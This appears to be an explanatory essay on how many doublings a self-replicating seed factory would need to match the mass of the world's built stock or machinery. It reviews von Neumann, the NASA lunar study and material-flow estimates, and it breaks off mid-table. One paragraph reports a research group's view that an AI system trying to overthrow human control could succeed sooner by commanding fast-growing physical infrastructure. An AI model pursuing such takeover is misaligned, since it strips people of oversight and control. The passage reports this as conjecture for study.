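# Doublings from a Tonne-Scale Seed Factory to the Mass of World Industry

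## What is a seed factory, and why count its doublings?

A seed factory is a starter set of machines that can make most or all of the parts for more of the same machines. Many proposals put it on the Moon or somewhere equally remote, where shipping a whole industry would be too expensive. The machines would instead build the industry from local rock. The idea is interesting beyond the Moon because the growth compounds. Once a set of machines has made a second set, both can make more, so the total mass doubles each round. In principle, a seed of one to a hundred tonnes could grow this way until it matched the mass of the world's machinery, or of everything people have built. How many doublings would that take, and how long would each one last?

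### Many machines together

A system that copies itself needs more than a robot that can assemble another robot. A robot arm contains motors, gearboxes, bearings, cable and chips. The copper in its motors came through a smelter and a wire-drawing machine, and the smelter is lined with heat-resistant brick fired in a kiln. The system has to include all of this equipment or get the products from outside. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, treats a single self-copying robot as unlikely for the same reason. The group expects that many machines, spread over many factories and making parts for one another, could copy themselves collectively even though none could do so alone.

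In that loose sense, the world economy is already a self-replicating industrial system. It makes its own lathes, cranes and power stations, with a great deal of human labour. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, note that an economy with people in it can replicate too. A seed factory differs because it is small and, in its purest form, runs without workers on site.

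In the lunar design in those proceedings, mining robots, modified from front loaders, strip soil from a circular pit around the factory. A chemical sector separates the soil into metals, heat-resistant materials and process chemicals. A fabrication sector casts parts from these and finishes them with lasers. Assembly robots fit the parts into machines, some of which go to the rim of the factory and extend it. A roof of solar cells spreads outward to power the larger floor. All the sectors have to grow in proportion, since twice as many furnaces with no more miners would leave half the furnaces idle.

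That factory grows by adding to its own mass. The NASA team also drew up a version that builds complete copies of itself, each a separate factory with its own mine. The team used "replication" for making a full physical copy, "growth" for adding mass to the original, and "production" for making goods while the machine itself stays unchanged. Replication and growth are equivalent for counting doublings, because two 100-tonne factories weigh as much as one 200-tonne factory.

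### From floating parts to lunar soil

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea its first rigorous form. In a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he asked whether a machine placed in a reservoir of floating components could assemble other machines exactly like itself. There were reasons to doubt that it could. He observed in later lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the one before. A machine that works from plans would also seem to need plans that contain the plans, and so on without end.

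Von Neumann solved this by separating building from copying. A constructor builds whatever machine its instructions describe, and a copier duplicates the instructions. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the copied instructions into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the machine builds another set of all three and gives it a copy of the instructions, so the new machine can repeat the process. The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because the copier duplicates them without interpreting them. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can produce only simpler machines, while those above it can produce machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

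With a small addition to the instructions, the same machine would also build some other machine each time it reproduced. The idea of a factory that both grows and makes goods descends from this design. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of these designs, calls such a device a "maker-replicator" and notes that von Neumann's scheme omits an energy supply and any means of maintaining itself.

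How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on the parts it is given. In an example from the NASA proceedings, a working robot stands beside a row of finished robots that lack only a fuse. It plugs a fuse into its neighbour, the neighbour starts up, and in a trivial sense the robot has reproduced. Nearly all the difficulty lies in making the finished robots. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore laid out a development programme in which the inputs get progressively cruder. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to make a copy in turn, which the team called the fertility test. Next the robot would make other useful objects as well. Then it would receive only bars, sheets and ingots and have to make the parts, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. In the last phase it would start from ore and soil.

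The study that produced this plan ran for about ten weeks in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara, and NASA published it in 1982. Freitas and Merkle (2004) write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that popular writers had been suggesting self-replicating robots through the 1970s, and that the idea was just beginning to appear in technical journals, where it had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". The NASA team chose a 100-tonne seed that would spend a year setting itself up and then make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year. They acknowledged that the factory might still have to import a few difficult parts from Earth.

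### Why people ask now

The NASA team wanted an industry on the Moon, but current interest comes mostly from AI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that once AI can do the cognitive work humans do, robots will proliferate, and a fully automated economy might double its output roughly every year. The related series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from a thought experiment in which free robots or AI systems replace every worker. The remaining limit on growth is then how fast existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. Today growth also depends on people, since a country that doubles its machines gains little without workers to run them.

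If labour stopped being the limit, a small industrial base might overtake a large one. Suppose an established industry weighs a thousand times as much as a new automated one. If the old industry doubles every thirty years, roughly as fast as countries' output has doubled in recent history, and the new one doubles every year, they will weigh the same after a little more than ten years. If both doubled at the same pace, the old industry would always be a thousand times heavier. Which industry ends up larger therefore depends much more on the difference in doubling times than on which starts out larger.

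Forethought thinks this affects who holds power. A nation that led in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. An AI system trying to overthrow human control might also succeed sooner, because many of the ways to do so depend on new physical infrastructure under the system's command. Forethought's companion essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and asks whether a country could gain one through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, describe a similar "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AI becomes lasting dominance as the leader keeps reinvesting.

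All of this is conjecture, and the Forethought essay discusses several objections. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. Countries trade, so it often makes sense to compare trading blocs rather than single countries, and a country with a quarter of world output could face a bloc with the other three quarters. No country makes every product its industry needs; semiconductors alone depend on steps carried out in many places. The essay gives most weight to the objection that latecomers can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the leading AI country, whichever that is, so the new machines might well be set up abroad from the start. The essay tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

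If a rival starts an identical seed factory two doublings after the leader, it stays at a quarter of the leader's mass for as long as both grow at the same pace, which is still large enough to matter. The leader's main advantage would be whatever it could do before the rival started, and the value of that depends on whether the whole growth takes months or decades.

On Earth, growth could start from existing factories instead of a hundred-tonne seed. Forethought expects existing factories to switch over to making robots, and a base of that size would need far fewer doublings. Starting from a small seed is the harder case, and the relevant one for a remote site or a group with no industry to convert.

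### The two formulas

The arithmetic is short. Call the existing mass that the growing system has to match the target mass. Then:

doubling count = log₂(target mass ÷ seed mass)

total time = doubling count × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio, written log₂, is the number of doublings needed to reach that ratio. On a calculator without a log₂ key, dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) gives the same number.

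A seed factory of 100 tonnes needs about ten doublings to reach 100,000 tonnes. Its mass grows to 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200, 6,400, 12,800, 25,600, 51,200 and finally 102,400 tonnes. This takes ten years if each doubling takes a year, or ten months if each takes a month. After five doublings the system weighs 3,200 tonnes, about 3 per cent of the target. The last doubling adds as much mass as the seed and all the earlier doublings combined.

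Each further thousandfold expansion takes about ten more doublings, so a millionfold expansion takes about twenty. Freitas and Merkle used that figure to argue against large self-replicating machinery as a business. If an industrial park or machine shop takes between about a month and a year to replicate itself, a millionfold expansion takes roughly 2 to 20 years. During that time the investor pays skilled operators and sells nothing, and the finished factory may be nearly obsolete. Cheap automated labour would weaken the argument about wages but not the one about obsolescence.

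Because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the target mass divided by the seed mass, a tenfold error in either mass changes the count by only 3.3 doublings. The project's length is proportional to the doubling time, so if the true doubling time is ten times longer, the project takes ten times as long.

The formula for total time also assumes a constant doubling time, but crowding could lengthen it. Two members of the NASA study, Taneja and Walsh, pointed out that when identical units are packed on flat ground, a unit surrounded by neighbours has nowhere to put a copy. The field then grows only at its edge, and the number of units increases with the square of time. Their colleagues replied that corridors for materials or a rearranged interior could keep the inner units working, so exponential growth might continue until something else stopped it.

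### Copy time and doubling time

The time a factory needs to build one copy of itself equals the doubling time of the whole system only if each factory works alone on its own copy, puts all its output into copying, and never wears out.

Factories that build each copy together multiply faster than factories that copy themselves separately. If one factory needs a year to build a copy, two working together need half a year to build the next, three need four months, and so on. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, which grows like the natural logarithm of the number of factories, so that number multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of doubling. The doubling time is therefore about eight months, although one factory working alone still needs a year to copy itself.

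Over many years that gap becomes very large. In Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table, 18 working years of separate copying bring the lunar factory to 13 million tonnes of output a year, while pooled copying brings it to 3.7 billion, about 280 times as much. The study's best-known claim, that the factory could match the industrial output of all human civilisation in 18 years, rests on the pooled figure. Those are working years, and the table allows two calendar years for each. The pooled figure is also an ideal case, since it assumes that all new machinery starts to contribute at once. In practice there is a construction lag, the delay between committing materials to new plant and that plant starting to produce. This lag matters more the faster a system grows, which is why the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* revisits its treatment of the lag.

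Wear and other uses of output, by contrast, make the doubling time longer than the copy time. A 100-tonne factory that makes 100 tonnes of machinery a year has a copy time of one year. If 10 of those tonnes replace worn-out equipment and 40 go to customers, 50 are left for growth. The factory's mass then rises by half each year, which gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years. At that rate, the ten doublings of the earlier example take 17 years, compared with ten years if the factory doubled once every copy time.

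Diversion can also stop growth altogether. In one of the NASA expansion plans, each factory builds three copies, then stops replicating and makes goods. Growth ends at 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Each factory could still copy itself as fast as before, but the system no longer has a doubling time. For a lunar factory, the team thought the best programme was probably to grow until capacity met demand, switch to production, and grow again when demand rose.

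The formula should therefore use the doubling time of the total mass, after subtracting wear, losses and whatever the owners take out for other purposes. Its other two inputs are the target mass and the seed mass.

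## How much does everything people have built weigh?

The in-use material stock is the heaviest target mass that anyone is likely to set for a seed factory. It is all the material now in buildings, infrastructure, machines, vehicles and other goods that last longer than a year. The stock was a little over 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt), or a trillion tonnes, in the middle of the 2010s and is probably 1,500 Gt or more today. That is more than the dry mass of all life on Earth.

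The figure depends first on what is counted. In *Delineating the Technosphere*, Galbraith, Faisal and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that would let Earth scientists treat human-made things as a sphere of their own, alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere. They exclude people, livestock, food, fuel, waste, ploughed soil and mine rubble. An earlier definition gave a far larger mass, most of it disturbed soil and sediment. Under the 2024 definition, an object stops counting when it can no longer serve its purpose, so an abandoned fortress is excluded unless someone repairs it and opens it as a museum. This narrower definition suits a seed factory, because a growing industry has no reason to match the mass of the world's mine waste.

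A road network can't be weighed directly, so every global total comes from a model. Most of these models use material-flow analysis, which tracks materials by mass from extraction through use to waste.

### From yearly inflows to a stock

Zibell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating material stocks in Europe*, compare a stock to the water in a bathtub. The level at any moment depends on everything that has run in and everything that has drained out. For a single year:

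stock at the end = stock at the start + inflow − outflow

By their estimate, about 2.3 Gt of material entered the European Union's stock in 2016 and 1.2 Gt left it, so the stock grew by roughly 1.1 Gt.

The outflow is hard to measure. Governments keep fairly good records of what their economies extract, import and produce, but waste statistics are patchy and tend to under-report excavated soil and demolition rubble. If modellers subtracted recorded waste from recorded inputs, every gap in either set of records would become an error in the estimated stock. An inflow-driven model avoids this by calculating the outflow from past inflows.

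The modellers first work out how many tonnes of each material entered use each year, going back a century or more. They start from production and trade statistics, subtract losses in manufacturing and construction, and add recycled material. They then divide each year's tonnage among end uses, splitting steel between buildings, cars and machines, for example, because the same material lasts longer in some products than in others. Materials also turn over at different rates. Asphalt makes up 7 per cent of the EU's stock but 32 per cent of the material leaving it, because road surfaces need frequent replacement.

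Then comes the lifetime curve, which gives the share of a year's batch that is still in use at each age. Modellers choose among several shapes. Arp, von Köckritz and colleagues (2026), in *IMAGE-materials 3.5.1.0*, a description of a model that projects material demand to 2100, use the Weibull curve for some products:

share still in use at age t = exp(−(t/λ)^s)

Here λ sets how long things last, and s sets how tightly their retirements cluster in time. With λ at 56 years and s at 3, the average lifetime is about 50 years. If houses followed this curve, 91 per cent of a batch would still stand after 25 years, 49 per cent after 50 and 9 per cent after 75.

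To get the stock in a given year, the modellers multiply each earlier batch by the share that survives to that year and add up the results. The rest is outflow, which becomes waste or scrap for recycling.

### A country that builds only concrete houses

Suppose a country builds only with concrete and puts 10 million tonnes of it into new houses every year. Every house stands for exactly 50 years. The stock of concrete in use grows to 10 million tonnes after one year, 100 million after ten, and 500 million after fifty. From the fifty-first year on, demolition removes 10 million tonnes a year, as much as construction adds, so the stock stays at 500 million tonnes for as long as building continues at that rate. A steady stock therefore equals the yearly inflow times the lifetime.

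If the houses' lifetimes followed the Weibull curve above, which averages about 50 years, the stock would settle at the same level. It would get there more slowly, because some houses would go out of use early and a few would last nearly a century.

Suppose the modellers assume a lifetime of 50 years, but the houses really last 60. The stock then settles at 600 million tonnes, so the modellers' estimate of 500 million is 17 per cent too low. If the country had been building for only 30 years, the mistake would make no difference, because no house would yet have reached either age.

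The world is closer to the young country than to the settled one, because inflows have grown for more than a century and much of what people have built is recent. Errors in assumed lifetimes therefore change the estimated stock much less than the simple rule suggests. If the concrete inflow had doubled every 20 years, for example, the last 50 years of building would account for 82 per cent of all the concrete ever poured. Raising the assumed lifetime from 50 years to 60 would then add only about 6 per cent to the stock, and lowering it to 40 would remove about 9 per cent.

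### Counting the objects instead

The other way to estimate the stock is to count things and multiply by what each one weighs. A surveyor in the concrete country would count a million houses, estimate 500 tonnes for each, and get 500 million tonnes without knowing the history of building there. This bottom-up method needs a count and an average weight for each kind of object, and either may be wrong. The surveyor might miss a village or base the 500 tonnes on a few unusually heavy houses.

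Bottom-up estimates can show where the mass is, while an inflow-driven model usually gives only a national total. Researchers have combined satellite images, land registers and volunteer-made street maps to plot the weight of buildings and roads across whole countries, in squares as small as ten metres a side. But counting takes a lot of work, and partly to avoid it, Fishman, Schandl and colleagues (2014) proposed reconstructing national stocks from historical flows in *Accounting for the Material Stock of Nations*. They tested this on the United States and Japan from 1930 to 2005. The American stock per person was much larger throughout, but the Japanese stock grew faster, and by 2005 both countries had between 310 and 375 tonnes per person.

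The most direct test of one method against the other at world scale is a McGill University master's thesis, *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass* (Matitia, 2022). Matitia multiplied the number of objects or structures in each of 23 classes by their typical content of nine materials, then compared the sum with the inflow-driven totals. She accounted for 66 per cent of the mass (± 33 percentage points). The two methods agreed within their margins of error for six of the nine materials.

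That could mean the inflow-driven totals are too high, but at least part of the gap probably comes from things nobody has inventoried. Galbraith and colleagues note that mass figures for dams and sewers are not usually available, and that records for heavy machinery and specialised buildings are very poor. Matitia's sum is best taken as a rough lower estimate. But the low end of her range, a third of the accepted total, would be hard to explain by missing objects alone.

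### The world's total

Krausmann, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2017), whose work Zibell and colleagues summarise, applied the inflow-driven method to the whole world and found that the stock grew 23-fold over the twentieth century, or about four and a half doublings. Building up and maintaining the stock took a quarter of all the material people used in 1900 and 55 per cent in 2010. Krausmann's group later estimated that the stock was 960 Gt in 2015.

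Models of that generation mostly gave the tonnes of each material, such as concrete or steel, without showing what it had been used for. *From extraction to end-uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) removed much of that limitation with a model called MISO2 (material inputs, stocks and outputs). The model follows 23 raw materials through 14 stages, from mining to waste management, and sorts the 20 materials that accumulate in the stock into 13 end uses. The results cover 177 countries for every year from 1900 to 2016. The world's stock in 2016 was 1,093 Gt.

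| End use | Stock in 2016 (Gt) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 313 | 29% |
| Residential buildings | 290 | 27% |
| Civil engineering | 243 | 22% |
| Non-residential buildings | 234 | 21% |
| Everything else | 13 | 1% |
| Total | 1,093 | 100% |

Civil engineering here includes railways, bridges, tunnels, water pipes, harbours, dams and the construction of power stations. The 13 Gt in the last row covers nine end uses, including machinery, vehicles and shorter-lived products.

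By mass, almost everything people have built is buildings and infrastructure, and most of that is mineral. In the EU, according to Zibell and colleagues' breakdown of the MISO2 figures, concrete makes up 49 per cent of the stock, loose sand and gravel 34 per cent, asphalt 7 per cent, and iron and steel 4 per cent, about the same as bricks. A seed factory that had to match the whole stock would spend most of its effort on quarrying, crushing and making cement, and metalworking would account for a small part of the tonnage.

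The stock is also very unevenly spread. Wiedenhofer and colleagues found about a tenfold difference per person between low-income and high-income countries.

### Bringing the figure up to date

The MISO2 results stop at 2016, and in March 2025 the model's home institute, at BOKU University in Vienna, was still extending the data to 2023. A more recent figure has to be calculated indirectly. The European Environment Agency's 2026 briefing *Material stocks in a circular economy* puts the EU's stock at 154 Gt in 2022, or 11 per cent of the world's, which implies a world total of 1,400 Gt. Because the agency rounds the share to a whole number, the total could be anywhere from about 1,340 to 1,470 Gt.

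Extrapolating past growth gives a similar answer. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products*, a review of 32 studies by Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025), reports that the world total in MISO2 grew by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 1,360 Gt in 2022. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the agency's briefing appears to build on Zibell and colleagues' report, which also uses MISO2. Their agreement does suggest that growth did not slow much between 2016 and 2022.

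Carrying the 1,400 Gt forward another four years gives about 1,620 Gt in 2026 at the old growth rate, and about 1,500 Gt at half that rate. A slowdown in construction alone would not stop the rise, because the stock grows as long as more material enters use than leaves it. The total for 2026 is therefore probably between 1,500 and 1,600 Gt. Using this range instead of the 2016 figure of 1,093 Gt adds about half a doubling to the target.

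The target would rise by about one doubling if poorer countries caught up with the EU, which had 344 tonnes per person in 2022. Eight billion people with that much each would need about 2,750 Gt, roughly twice the 2022 total.

### How wrong could it be?

Wiedenhofer and colleagues say their data are weakest for sand and gravel and for lower-income countries. Many countries report the extraction and trade of sand and gravel poorly, although these minerals account for a large part of the mass. If loose sand and gravel make up a third of the world's stock, as they do in the EU, and the estimate for them is 50 per cent too high or too low, the total is off by about 17 per cent.

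Streeck and colleagues found that estimates disagree more as countries' incomes fall, and that studies of how much material a building contains come mostly from the richer parts of the world. But low-income countries have much less material per person, so the least reliable figures cover a small part of the total mass and matter less for counting doublings.

Lifetimes are hard to estimate partly because the evidence doesn't exist yet. If most of the houses from a given decade are still standing, nobody can know their average lifetime. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the total while the stock is growing, as the example of the concrete country showed, but a larger effect on estimates of waste.

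Bottom-up studies also have problems. Streeck and colleagues mention that estimates of American floor space from statistics and from satellite images differ by a factor of three, and that one study of bridges found 38 per cent more concrete in the substructures than the drawings showed. Studies also differ in what they count. For example, including equipment such as ventilation systems can noticeably change an estimate for roads.

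Streeck and colleagues compared models by dividing the highest estimate of each stock by the lowest. For global stocks by end use, the median ratio was 2.1, with a range from 1.6 for roads to 7 for non-residential buildings. Estimates for one material in one use differed more, by up to a hundredfold for copper in non-residential buildings. When modellers varied the assumptions within a single model, the results for a material across the whole economy typically differed by a factor of only 1.2. Only seven of the fifteen global studies published any such range. A narrow range from one model probably reflects how similar its runs are more than how close they come to the truth.

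The agreement among the best-known totals also should not count for too much. Galbraith and colleagues estimated 1,020 Gt for around 2019, close to the 960 and 1,093 Gt above, but they took many of their figures from MISO2, and Krausmann and Wiedenhofer worked on all three estimates. Matitia's count is more independent but also the least certain.

Because the doubling count is a logarithm, a true target mass of k times the estimate changes it by log₂(k), whatever the seed weighs.

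| True mass compared with the estimate | Change in doubling count |
|---|---|
| Half | −1.0 |
| 30% less | −0.5 |
| 20% less | −0.3 |
| 20% more | +0.3 |
| 30% more | +0.4 |
| 50% more | +0.6 |
| Twice | +1.0 |

An error of a few tens of per cent therefore moves the count by about half a doubling or less. If Matitia's central figure of 66 per cent is right and her inventory is complete, the count falls by 0.6. The sevenfold disagreement over non-residential buildings has a limited effect because those buildings are only about a fifth of the total. If MISO2's figure for them is seven times too low, the real total stock in 2016 was about 2,500 Gt, which adds 1.2 doublings. If it is seven times too high, the count falls by 0.3.

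The number of doublings depends far more on which target is chosen than on how precisely that target is measured. Excluding buildings and infrastructure from the 2016 stock leaves 13 Gt, 1/84 of the total, which takes 6.4 fewer doublings to reach.

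## How much of that is machinery and industrial plant?

Most of the 13 Gt outside buildings and infrastructure consists of goods other than machinery, such as lorries, wardrobes and library books. The best figure for machinery alone is about 5 Gt in 2016, less than half a per cent of everything people have built. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery*, took it from MISO2, the model that Wiedenhofer and colleagues used for the 1,093 Gt total. They call machinery the least researched major part of the world's material use, so the figure needs checking against other evidence.

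### What counts as a machine

Hertwich and colleagues define machinery and equipment as the tools people use to produce things or to provide services directly to consumers. They treat vehicles, buildings and infrastructure as separate categories, and MISO2 also counts vehicles separately. Zibell and colleagues list the model's smaller end uses for the EU, which give an idea of what the 13 Gt contains.

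| End use in the EU, 2016 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Machinery and equipment | 600 |
| Motor vehicles and trailers | 425 |
| Furniture and other manufactured goods | 310 |
| Printed matter | 250 |
| Other transport equipment | 200 |
| Electrical equipment | 110 |
| Food packaging | 80 |
| Everything else | 121 |
| Total | 2,096 |

All vehicles together weigh slightly more than machinery, and printed paper weighs more than twice as much as electrical equipment. Machinery makes up 29 per cent of this group in the EU and about 38 per cent worldwide, possibly because so much manufacturing takes place outside Europe.

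It is less clear what the 5 Gt covers. It probably includes some household appliances, because the machinery industry also makes washing machines and refrigerators, and a model that tracks materials need not exclude machines bought by households. National accounts, by contrast, count a dishwasher as capital in a restaurant but as consumption in a home. If two billion households each owned 150 kg of appliances, these would weigh 0.3 Gt, or 6 per cent of the total. The 5 Gt may also include electrical equipment and computers, which MISO2 lists separately. If it does not, adding them would raise the machinery total by 19 per cent in the EU, or about a quarter of a doubling.

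### Following the metal

National accounts record how much companies spend on machines, but no statistics office records how much the machines weigh. *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) converts that spending into quantities of metal using input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry.

The conversion has to follow the whole supply chain. Suppose machine builders use 100 kg of metal for every €1,000 of machinery they sell, and also buy €200 of components from other machine builders. Those components took 20 kg of metal, the components inside them took 4 kg, and so on. The series 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … adds up to 125 kg, which is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2). With many industries, the same calculation uses matrices:

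metal footprint = s (I − A)⁻¹ K

K is the spending on new machinery, and A is what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its own output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1, and s is the metal each industry uses directly per unit of output. Jiang and colleagues covered 200 kinds of product in 49 countries and regions.

This gave them the metal that went into each year's new machines. They then added up the yearly amounts using lifetime curves, as material-flow models do. Machines last roughly 10 to 30 years, so the calculation had to start in 1970, although the tables begin in 1995. For the missing years, they assumed that industries bought from one another in the same proportions as in 1995 to 1997.

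The metal footprint of the machinery in use rose from 3.3 Gt in 2000 to 7.3 Gt in 2019, a little more than one doubling in 19 years. In 2019 China had 2.3 Gt, the United States 1.1 Gt, Japan 0.6 Gt and India 0.3 Gt. In 2000 China's total was 37 per cent of the American total.

The world's machines probably weigh a good deal less than 7.3 Gt. A metal footprint counts all the metal used along the supply chain, including lathe shavings and rejected castings. Jiang and colleagues had no reliable data on these losses, so they made no correction and warn that the resulting stock may be too high. Their definition of machinery also includes cars, lorries, ships, aircraft and furniture.

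Some omissions lower the estimate instead. The footprint leaves out the plastic, rubber and glass in machines, and all the machines that households buy. The metal data cover metal from ore, so steel made from scrap may be missing too.

The later paper by Hertwich and colleagues uses the same method but a narrower definition, which leaves out vehicles and unspecified manufactured goods. Under that definition, roughly 0.4 Gt of metal a year goes into new machinery, compared with about 0.7 Gt in 2019 under the broad one, although the lower figure describes the past decade as a whole. Hertwich and colleagues also calculate that giving everyone in the world as much machinery as an American has would take 15 Gt of metal. That implies just under 2 tonnes per American, compared with 3.4 tonnes under the broad definition.

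Both comparisons leave a little under 60 per cent of the original footprint. If the same share holds for the world's stock, the 7.3 Gt shrinks to about 4.2 Gt. This is close to 5 Gt, although the 4.2 Gt counts the metal used in making machines and the 5 Gt counts all the materials in them. The underlying models also differ, as one starts from money and the other from tonnes. The gap between the two figures is a quarter of a doubling.

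Many of these machines are used outside industry. Jiang and colleagues found that manufacturing and mining use about 40 per cent of machinery, measured by the carbon emitted in making it. Services use 30 per cent, and utilities, transport, farming and construction share most of the rest. If the 5 Gt divides in the same way, mines and factories hold about 2 Gt, though this is a rough estimate because the breakdown includes vehicles. A seed factory meant to match only industrial machinery could therefore aim for 2 Gt, which takes 1.3 fewer doublings.

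### The yearly flow

Under the broad definition, the metal going into new machinery grew from 0.2 Gt in 1995 to 0.7 Gt in 2019, when it was about a third of all the metal the world used. China accounted for 0.3 Gt of the 2019 total, up from 0.02 Gt in 1995.

Much of this metal only keeps the stock of machines from shrinking. In rich economies, at least 80 per cent of machinery investment over the decade to 2019 replaced machines that had gone out of use. In China and much of the rest of Asia, about half of such investment expanded the stock.

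The world's annual output of new machinery could also serve as a target. A seed factory that made its own weight in machines every year would match that output when it weighed about 0.7 Gt, or 0.4 Gt excluding vehicles. It would get there roughly three doublings before matching the 5 Gt of machinery already in use. A claim that a seed factory could "match world industry" may therefore refer to either a year's output or the accumulated machines.

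### Steel and counted objects

The European Environment Agency puts machinery in the EU at 1.4 tonnes per person in 2022. The world's 5 Gt of machinery in 2016 came to about 0.7 tonnes per person. A twofold difference is plausible, since machinery is concentrated in richer countries. But the agency's figure also appears to come from MISO2, so the comparison isn't an independent check on the model. If all eight billion people had as much machinery per person as the EU, the world would have about 11 Gt, a little more than one doubling above the 2016 figure.

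Another check is to compare machinery with the EU's stock of iron and steel, which makes up 4 per cent of its 344 tonnes per person, or nearly 14 tonnes. Even if machinery were made entirely of steel, it would account for only about a tenth of that stock. This seems to conflict with the finding that a quarter to a third of the metal used worldwide each year goes into new machinery.

Lifetimes explain most of the difference. Suppose machinery takes a quarter of each year's metal and lasts 15 years, while the rest goes into things that last 50 years. A steady stock equals inflow times lifetime, so machinery would settle at 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 years' worth of metal, and everything else at 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. Machinery would then make up about 9 per cent of the stock. The actual world share is probably somewhat higher, because the stock is still growing and long-lived structures have had less time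 to accumulate.

A count of objects supports the 13 Gt more than the 5 Gt. *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus* (van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) counts buildings, vehicles, machines and other things, and puts the total at 81 tonnes per person worldwide. Buildings and transport infrastructure make up 97.5 per cent of this. That leaves about 2 tonnes per person for machinery, vehicles, electricity infrastructure, furniture and appliances, or 16 Gt for eight billion people. This is similar to MISO2's 13 Gt, although the count includes power stations, whose construction MISO2 puts under civil engineering, and leaves out books and packaging.

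Counting machines separately is harder because few have a published list of materials. Hertwich and colleagues looked for such lists in ecoinvent, a widely used database of how products are made. Ecoinvent describes a hydraulic lift as three metals, a cable and some electronic components, and it has data on one conveyor belt, so a world total based on entries like these would be a weak test.

The stock has also grown since 2016. If the mass of machinery kept rising at about 4.3 per cent a year, as its metal footprint did between 2000 and 2019, it would be around 7.6 Gt in 2026, which would add 0.6 of a doubling. The advantage of the 5 Gt figure is that it is for the same year and from the same model as the figures for buildings and infrastructure.

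### Why book value is too low

One could also estimate the world's machinery from the value of capital in company or national accounts. The result would be too small, because accountants write machines off faster than their owners scrap them.

Suppose a firm buys one machine a year. Each machine works for 15 years and is then scrapped, while its book value falls by 15 per cent a year. The firm eventually owns 15 working machines. On the books, the newest is worth its full price, a five-year-old one 44 per cent of that and a ten-year-old one 20 per cent. All 15 together are worth about as much as six new ones, so the physical stock is about 2.5 times the book value.

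Jiang and colleagues made the same comparison for whole countries, calculating the stock first with lifetime curves and then with depreciation rates. In Japan, the United States and Germany, the physical stock was two to three times the depreciated one. The gap was smaller in countries such as China and Turkey, which had bought much of their machinery recently. In the example, a firm that started buying three years ago would own three machines with a book value of 2.6.

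Using book value for a rich country would therefore lower the doubling count by 1 to 1.6. But old machines often work more slowly and break down more, and some stand idle, so someone who wanted to match productive capacity rather than weight could reasonably set the target below the physical stock. The physical figure is also uncertain because it depends on assumed machine lifetimes. Jiang and colleagues took some of these lifetimes from a study of Dutch manufacturers, and firms in poorer countries may well keep their machines longer.

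### Factories, power stations and pipes

Industrial plant includes machines and the floors, foundations, roofs, power and water supplies they need. It weighs far more than the machines alone, but how much more is poorly known. MISO2 counts factories with offices, shops, schools and hospitals in the 234 Gt of non-residential buildings, and power stations and water pipes in the 243 Gt of civil engineering.

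Industrial plant would weigh 5 Gt, the same as machinery, if none of those structures belonged to industry, and 482 Gt if all of them did. The second figure is nearly a hundred times the first, a difference of 6.6 doublings.

Neither extreme is believable, since factories do have buildings and most bridges are not part of one. Some assumptions about industry's share narrow the range:

| Industry's share of non-residential buildings | Industry's share of civil engineering | Industrial plant, including 5 Gt of machinery |
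|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 33 Gt |
| 25% | 10% | 88 Gt |
| 50% | 30% | 195 Gt |

These shares are guesses. They suggest a range of about 30 to 200 Gt, which is still 2.7 doublings wide.

The power sector's part may be modest. Van Engelenburg and colleagues count all electricity infrastructure within the 2 tonnes per person that also cover vehicles, machinery, furniture and appliances, so it weighs less than 16 Gt worldwide, a small part of the 243 Gt of civil engineering. But they warn that their count leaves out concrete in some industrial, infrastructural and military uses, so it may miss some of the heaviest structures.

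Their total is also 64 tonnes per person below MISO2's 145 tonnes, a gap of nearly 500 Gt for the world. Some of the missing mass may be factory floors and foundations, and some is probably sand and gravel under other structures. Matitia's inventory leaves a similar gap. Studies disagree even where good data exist. Streeck (2022) found that estimates of total stocks for buildings and the power sector in the United States and Canada differed by up to a factor of three between studies that covered the same things.

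The right target, machinery or industrial plant, depends on what the seed's own mass includes. A seed sent to the Moon would be mostly machines and would make floors and foundations from local rock after landing, so a fair comparison counts only machines on both sides of the ratio. But if the growing system has to put up every building its machines need, the mass it must dig, process and move is closer to the figure for industrial plant.

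That leaves four target masses for the doubling count:

| Target | Mass | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 5 Gt | Machines and equipment in 2016, probably with some household appliances but without vehicles |
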